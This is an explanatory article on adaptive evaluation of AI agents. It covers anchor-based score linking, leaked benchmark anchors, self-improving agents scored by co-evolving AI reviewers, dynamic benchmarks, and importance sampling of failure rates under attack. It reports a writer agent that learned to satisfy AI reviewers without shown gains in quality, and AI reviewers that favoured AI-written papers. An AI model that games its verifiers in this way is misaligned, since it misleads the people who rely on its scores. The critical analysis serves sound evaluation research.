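The anchors haven't changed, but they look easier next to the autumn mailboxes, so the autumn mailboxes must be harder by about 0.7. An assistant that passes 60% of average spring mailboxes has an ability of 0.4 on the spring scale. If it later passes 50% of average autumn mailboxes, its ability is 0 on the autumn scale, or 0.7 on the spring scale. It would now pass about 67% of average spring mailboxes, so it has improved even though its score fell.

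With the two-parameter model, the scales can also differ in unit size, so the conversion becomes θ_spring = A × θ_autumn + B. Three anchors are too few for a real test, because an error in any one moves every converted score. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) gives more weight to anchors with more responses and drops those with unstable estimates. It then repeats the linking for many plausible sets of difficulties, so the margin of error on each score includes the uncertainty of the link.

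### Leaked and saturated anchors

Anchors leak easily because the tester reuses them. Suppose a fourth anchor has a difficulty of 0.5 in spring, and its solution then reaches the training data of most models. In autumn its difficulty appears to be −2.2, a difference of 2.7. Including it raises the average difference from 0.7 to 1.2, so the autumn assistant seems able to pass 77% of average spring mailboxes. This one leak makes every agent in the autumn test look better, including any that never saw the solution. A tester can spot the leaked anchor because its difference is much larger than the others. If all the anchors leaked together, their differences would still be similar, and the tester would need a fresh set to detect the leak.

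Anchors also saturate. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so the tester has to add harder anchors while the old ones still separate some agents. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* starts with items that at least one reference model passes between 20% and 80% of the time. When a new model falls outside the reference models' range, the method generates items near that model's limit and links them to the existing scale.

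Each replacement adds some error. If every link has an independent standard error of 0.1, a comparison across nine links has a standard error of 0.3, which is as large as the improvement in the example.

### Linking through agents

Researchers can link two tests that have no scenarios in common by giving both to the same agents. This works better for AI models than for students, because a frozen model doesn't learn from the first test or get tired. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* uses this approach to put separate parts of a large question bank on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI links 41 benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them, a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

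The quality of the link between two versions of a test depends on which agents are used to make it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared seven AI systems' results on two versions of METR's time-horizon test. A doubling on the old version corresponded to multiplying the result on the new one by about 2.3, with a margin of error from 2.0 to 2.6. Adding a constant to the logarithm of the old results would therefore misestimate the strongest and weakest systems. Even a correction that accounts for this is rough, because it is based on only seven systems. Detecting a 10% departure from a constant shift would take about 23 to 31 systems, so the paper recommends choosing a panel in advance that covers different model families and the whole range of earlier scores.

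### Version numbers and records

A test needs a new version number whenever its generator, adversary, selection rule, verifier or anchor set changes. In an adaptive evaluation, the version number alone doesn't identify the test an agent took, so the tester also has to save the scenarios, their order and the full runs.

Such records are often missing. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies of attacks on agents, all with some public code or data, and 11 security benchmarks. The results were hard to compare or reproduce because measures of success differed and records of the agents' state during a run were incomplete.

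### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) changes the verifier on purpose. In this system, AI agents search for better agents by rewriting the code around a language model, without changing the model. The system improves verifiers in the same way. For example, it develops programs that write scientific papers alongside programs that review them, and uses a reviewer's verdicts as the writers' scores. The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, in which species have to keep adapting because their competitors do.

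The system replaces reviewers under four rules:

1. Between two checkpoints, one frozen reviewer scores every writer.
2. At a checkpoint, the current reviewer and its challengers judge an anchor set of papers with known accept-or-reject decisions. A challenger takes over only if it scores higher.
3. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. It keeps the papers, and the new reviewer scores them when the search returns to their writer.
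4. The gaps between checkpoints grow, for example by doubling each time, so replacements become rarer.

The comparison in rule 2 uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, such as the fifth percentile of the plausible values. A challenger that judges 9 out of 10 papers correctly has an estimate of about 64%, while a current reviewer that judges 85 out of 100 correctly has an estimate of about 78% and keeps its place.

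Rule 3 matters because the old scores measured approval by a different reviewer. When Iacob and colleagues kept those scores, a new reviewer hardly changed the ranking of agents (the rank correlation stayed at 0.90 or above). When they erased the scores, the ranking changed clearly and did not return to the old order.

Rule 4 limits how many old results must be rescored. In a search with 1,000 evaluations, doubling the gap between checkpoints each time means rescoring at most 2,000 results in total. With a checkpoint after every evaluation, the total could reach about 500,000.

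On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the system's best coder passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the coder from a search with a fixed verifier. Both searches could run the benchmark's own tests, but the new system also had a code reviewer that improved during the search. Each method was run only once, so the evidence for the difference is weak. The published rates for the two coders are all multiples of 1/28, so the held-out set may have only 28 tasks, which would make the gap two tasks.

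Paper writing shows how much a score can depend on the verifier. Four AI reviewers accepted 1%, 12%, 64% and 10% of the papers by the writer from the fixed-verifier search, an average of 21.8%. The new system's best writer averaged 40.5%, and all four reviewers accepted more of its papers. One of the reviewers came from the new system, but the other three still accepted the new writer's papers 1.7 times as often. No human experts judged the papers, so the result shows that the writer got better at satisfying AI reviewers, but it may not have written better papers.

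The gains on mathematical proofs were narrow. Three AI graders marked each proof out of 7:

| Prover | Search cost (million tokens) | Mean grade | Proofs with at least 6 | Proofs with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built system | none | 4.07 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Fixed-verifier search | 21.5 | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| New system, best all-round agent | 37.9 | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| New system, best prover | 88.0 | 4.33 | 61.7% | 48.3% |

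The standard errors are about 0.4 for the mean grade and 6.4 points for the percentages, so chance could explain these differences. The best prover also earned full marks less often than the hand-built system. Without the new system's own grader on the panel, its mean grade was 4.03, against the hand-built system's 4.08. In an article for general readers, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues call the wins on proofs narrow.

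A reviewer can improve only in ways that the anchor set detects. If the system checks each candidate on all N anchor papers, every replacement must get at least one more paper right than the reviewer it replaces, so there can be at most N replacements. The anchor's errors also carry over to the reviewers, and repeated selection on one set can overfit the reviewer to it, just as developers can overfit to a held-out test.

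Iacob and colleagues tried to overcome this limit by adding a goal. A reviewer from the fixed-verifier search had accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The new system collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the anchor papers and about 30% of the AI-written ones. Equal rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody checked. The reviewer was also too strict on the anchor papers, half of which had been accepted.

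The anchor makes reviewers, but not writers, comparable throughout the search. A writer's score is valid only until the next replacement, so Iacob and colleagues had to use a separate, fixed panel to compare the final writers. An evaluator for office assistants would need the same final step.

### A Lean benchmark that gets harder

A formal proof checker avoids the problem of a changing verifier. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The agents rewrote their own code over 15 generations, and the problems got harder while the proof checker stayed the same.

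The benchmark had 76 problems, ranging from one-step exercises to university competition questions. When the best agent in a generation solved more than 30% of the problems, the system retired up to six that every agent in that generation had solved. It added problems from the next level only if the best agent had solved at least 70% of the current level.

To keep scores comparable, the system reran the best agent on the new benchmark and updated a difficulty coefficient:

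c_new = c_old × (old score / new score).

If the best agent scores 40% before the change and 32% after it, a coefficient of 1.00 rises to 1.25 (1.00 × 40/32). Another agent that solves 36% of the new benchmark gets an adjusted score of 45% (36% × 1.25).

The coefficient rose from 1.00 to 3.17 during the run. Li and colleagues also tested selected agents on 244 held-out competition problems. The starting agent solved 12.7% of them and the best agent from generation 15 solved 45.1%. Multiplying the published scores by the coefficients shows how well the adjustment worked:

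| Generation | Raw score | Coefficient | Adjusted score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 1.00 | 37% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 61.8% | 1.11 | 69% | 38.9% |
| 9 | 32.9% | 2.07 | 68% | 11.9% |
| 13 | 29.0% | 3.17 | 92% | 40.6% |
| 15 | 30.3% | 3.17 | 96% | 45.1% |

The agents from generations 2 and 9 have almost the same adjusted score, but one solved more than three times as many held-out problems as the other. The agent from generation 9 did no better than the starting agent. The held-out problems are a narrower mix than the benchmark, which may explain part of the mismatch, but the adjusted scores were still a poor guide to ability on new problems.

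Linking through a single agent has two weaknesses. It assumes that new problems lower every agent's score by the same proportion, although agents have different strengths. It also uses the top-scoring agent, whose high score is partly luck. Suppose an agent's true rate is 40%, but it scores 42% by luck and then 40% when rerun on an equally hard benchmark. The coefficient rises by 5% when it should stay the same. The coefficient rose 11 times in this run, and an error of that size each time would inflate it by a factor of 1.7.

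Li and colleagues also ran the search with a fixed benchmark. The two highest-scoring agents from that run solved 32.0% and 26.6% of the held-out problems, well below the 45.1% reached with the changing benchmark. The researchers attribute the gap to the harder problems in the changing benchmark. But the agent from generation 2 had already reached 38.9%, when the coefficient was only 1.11, so most of the advantage appeared before the benchmark had become much harder. The researchers ran each version only once, and tested nine agents from the run with the changing benchmark and two from the other. The advantage could therefore come from a lucky early change to the code.

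### Why progress can stall

A changing test can also stop improving the agents that train on it. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied this with a simple model of image or text classification:

1. Developers fit a classifier to the current data, with an error rate of at most ε.
2. People find all the cases in the real world that this classifier gets wrong.
3. The next dataset mixes the original data with the mistakes of every classifier so far, in equal parts.
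4. The final answer to each case is a majority vote of all the classifiers.

Suppose ε is 1% and the original data match the real world. Half of the second dataset consists of the first classifier's mistakes, so the second classifier can repeat at most 2% of them. The two classifiers are therefore wrong together on at most 0.02% of real cases. Adding up the possible overlaps among three classifiers' errors gives a voting error of at most 11ε², or 0.11%.

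After three rounds, further progress isn't guaranteed. Shirali and colleagues proved that for any number of rounds there is a problem on which the vote can still be wrong at least ε²/8 of the time. This happens because each old set of mistakes becomes a smaller part of the mix, so a new classifier can get more of it wrong and still have a total error below ε. A more complicated design, which runs three rounds of this process three times, reduces the error to the order of ε³.

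Wrong labels make things worse because no classifier can reliably predict random labels, so the people in step 2 keep finding those cases and adding them. If the share of random labels exceeds ε, these cases can become a substantial part of the data. An evaluator for office assistants that kept every mailbox on which an assistant failed would collect impossible mailboxes in the same way.

In simulations with small models on two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 for images and SNLI for text, the voting error levelled off above zero even though a perfect solution existed. This suggests that the worst case could matter in practice.

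The assumption that matters most for current AI is that ε stays the same in every round. If a new model generation halves ε, the upper limit of 11ε² falls to a quarter of its value, and progress can continue. The result also covers only a fixed set of real-world cases, not new ones that attackers invent. The assumption that people find every mistake is unrealistic, but relaxing it would only make progress harder.

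### From test results to failure rates in use

An adaptive evaluation concentrates on hard scenarios, so its raw failure rate is usually much higher than the rate in real use. If the tester knows how often each kind of scenario occurs, reweighting can correct this. Suppose forged invoice requests make up 0.1% of the assistant's work but half of the test. The assistant fails on 20% of them and on 0.1% of everything else. The raw failure rate is about 10%, but the rate in use is

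0.001 × 20% + 0.999 × 0.1% ≈ 0.12%.

More generally, the tester can use importance sampling, which multiplies each failure by a weight p/q, where p is the scenario's probability in use and q is its probability in the test, and then divides the total by the number of runs. In a test with 2,000 runs, the assistant would fail on about 200 forged requests and one ordinary task. Each failure on a forged request has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the failure on an ordinary task has a weight of 0.999/0.5 ≈ 2. The ordinary failure therefore contributes five times as much as the other 200 together. The estimate would be 0.02% with no ordinary failures, which happens 37% of the time, and 0.22% with two.

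This test measures the danger from forged requests well but estimates the overall rate poorly. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) shows that the estimate is most precise when q is proportional to p times the square root of the scenario's failure probability. By this rule, forged requests should make up only about 1.4% of the test.

Uesato and colleagues applied the idea to a simulated car and a simulated humanoid. The typical humanoid agent fell only about once in 110,000 attempts, so they could not learn its weaknesses from its own falls. They therefore trained a failure predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. When they used this predictor to choose starting positions, they found a failure after about 33 attempts. For the car, the median number of attempts needed to find a failure dropped from 1,000 to five.

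Estimating the failure rate was harder than finding one failure. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, the method needed 750 attempts instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. A predictor that misses one kind of failure usually makes the estimate too low, because those failures rarely appear in the sample. If q is zero for a scenario that can cause failures, that scenario is never sampled, so weighting can't correct the estimate.

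Recent work applies similar methods to language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. For most requests, 1,000 importance samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) looked for rare errors on tests that models have almost mastered, and mixed in ordinary samples to limit the weights. If at least 10% of the samples come from ordinary use, no weight can exceed 10.

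*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require a separate sampling distribution. The method tracks the model's internal activity while the model writes, and regularly shifts sampling effort to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the rare failure.

### When attackers choose their targets

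Reweighting assumes that p, the probability of a scenario in use, doesn't depend on where the agent is weak. This is reasonable for bad weather or unusual road layouts, but an attacker who learns that forged invoice requests work will send more of them. If s is their share of the assistant's work, the overall failure rate is

0.1% + 19.9% × s.

At the original share of 0.1%, the rate is 0.12%. If attackers raise the share to 10%, the rate rises to 2.1%, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

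Past data can't supply the correct s, because publishing the test or fixing another weakness may change what attackers do. A tester can still report the 0.12% as an estimate for last year's mix of work. For security, the 20% failure rate on forged requests and the number of attempts an attacker can make are more useful. Publishing the failure rate for each kind of scenario also lets a company use its own estimate of s and recalculate when the attacks change.
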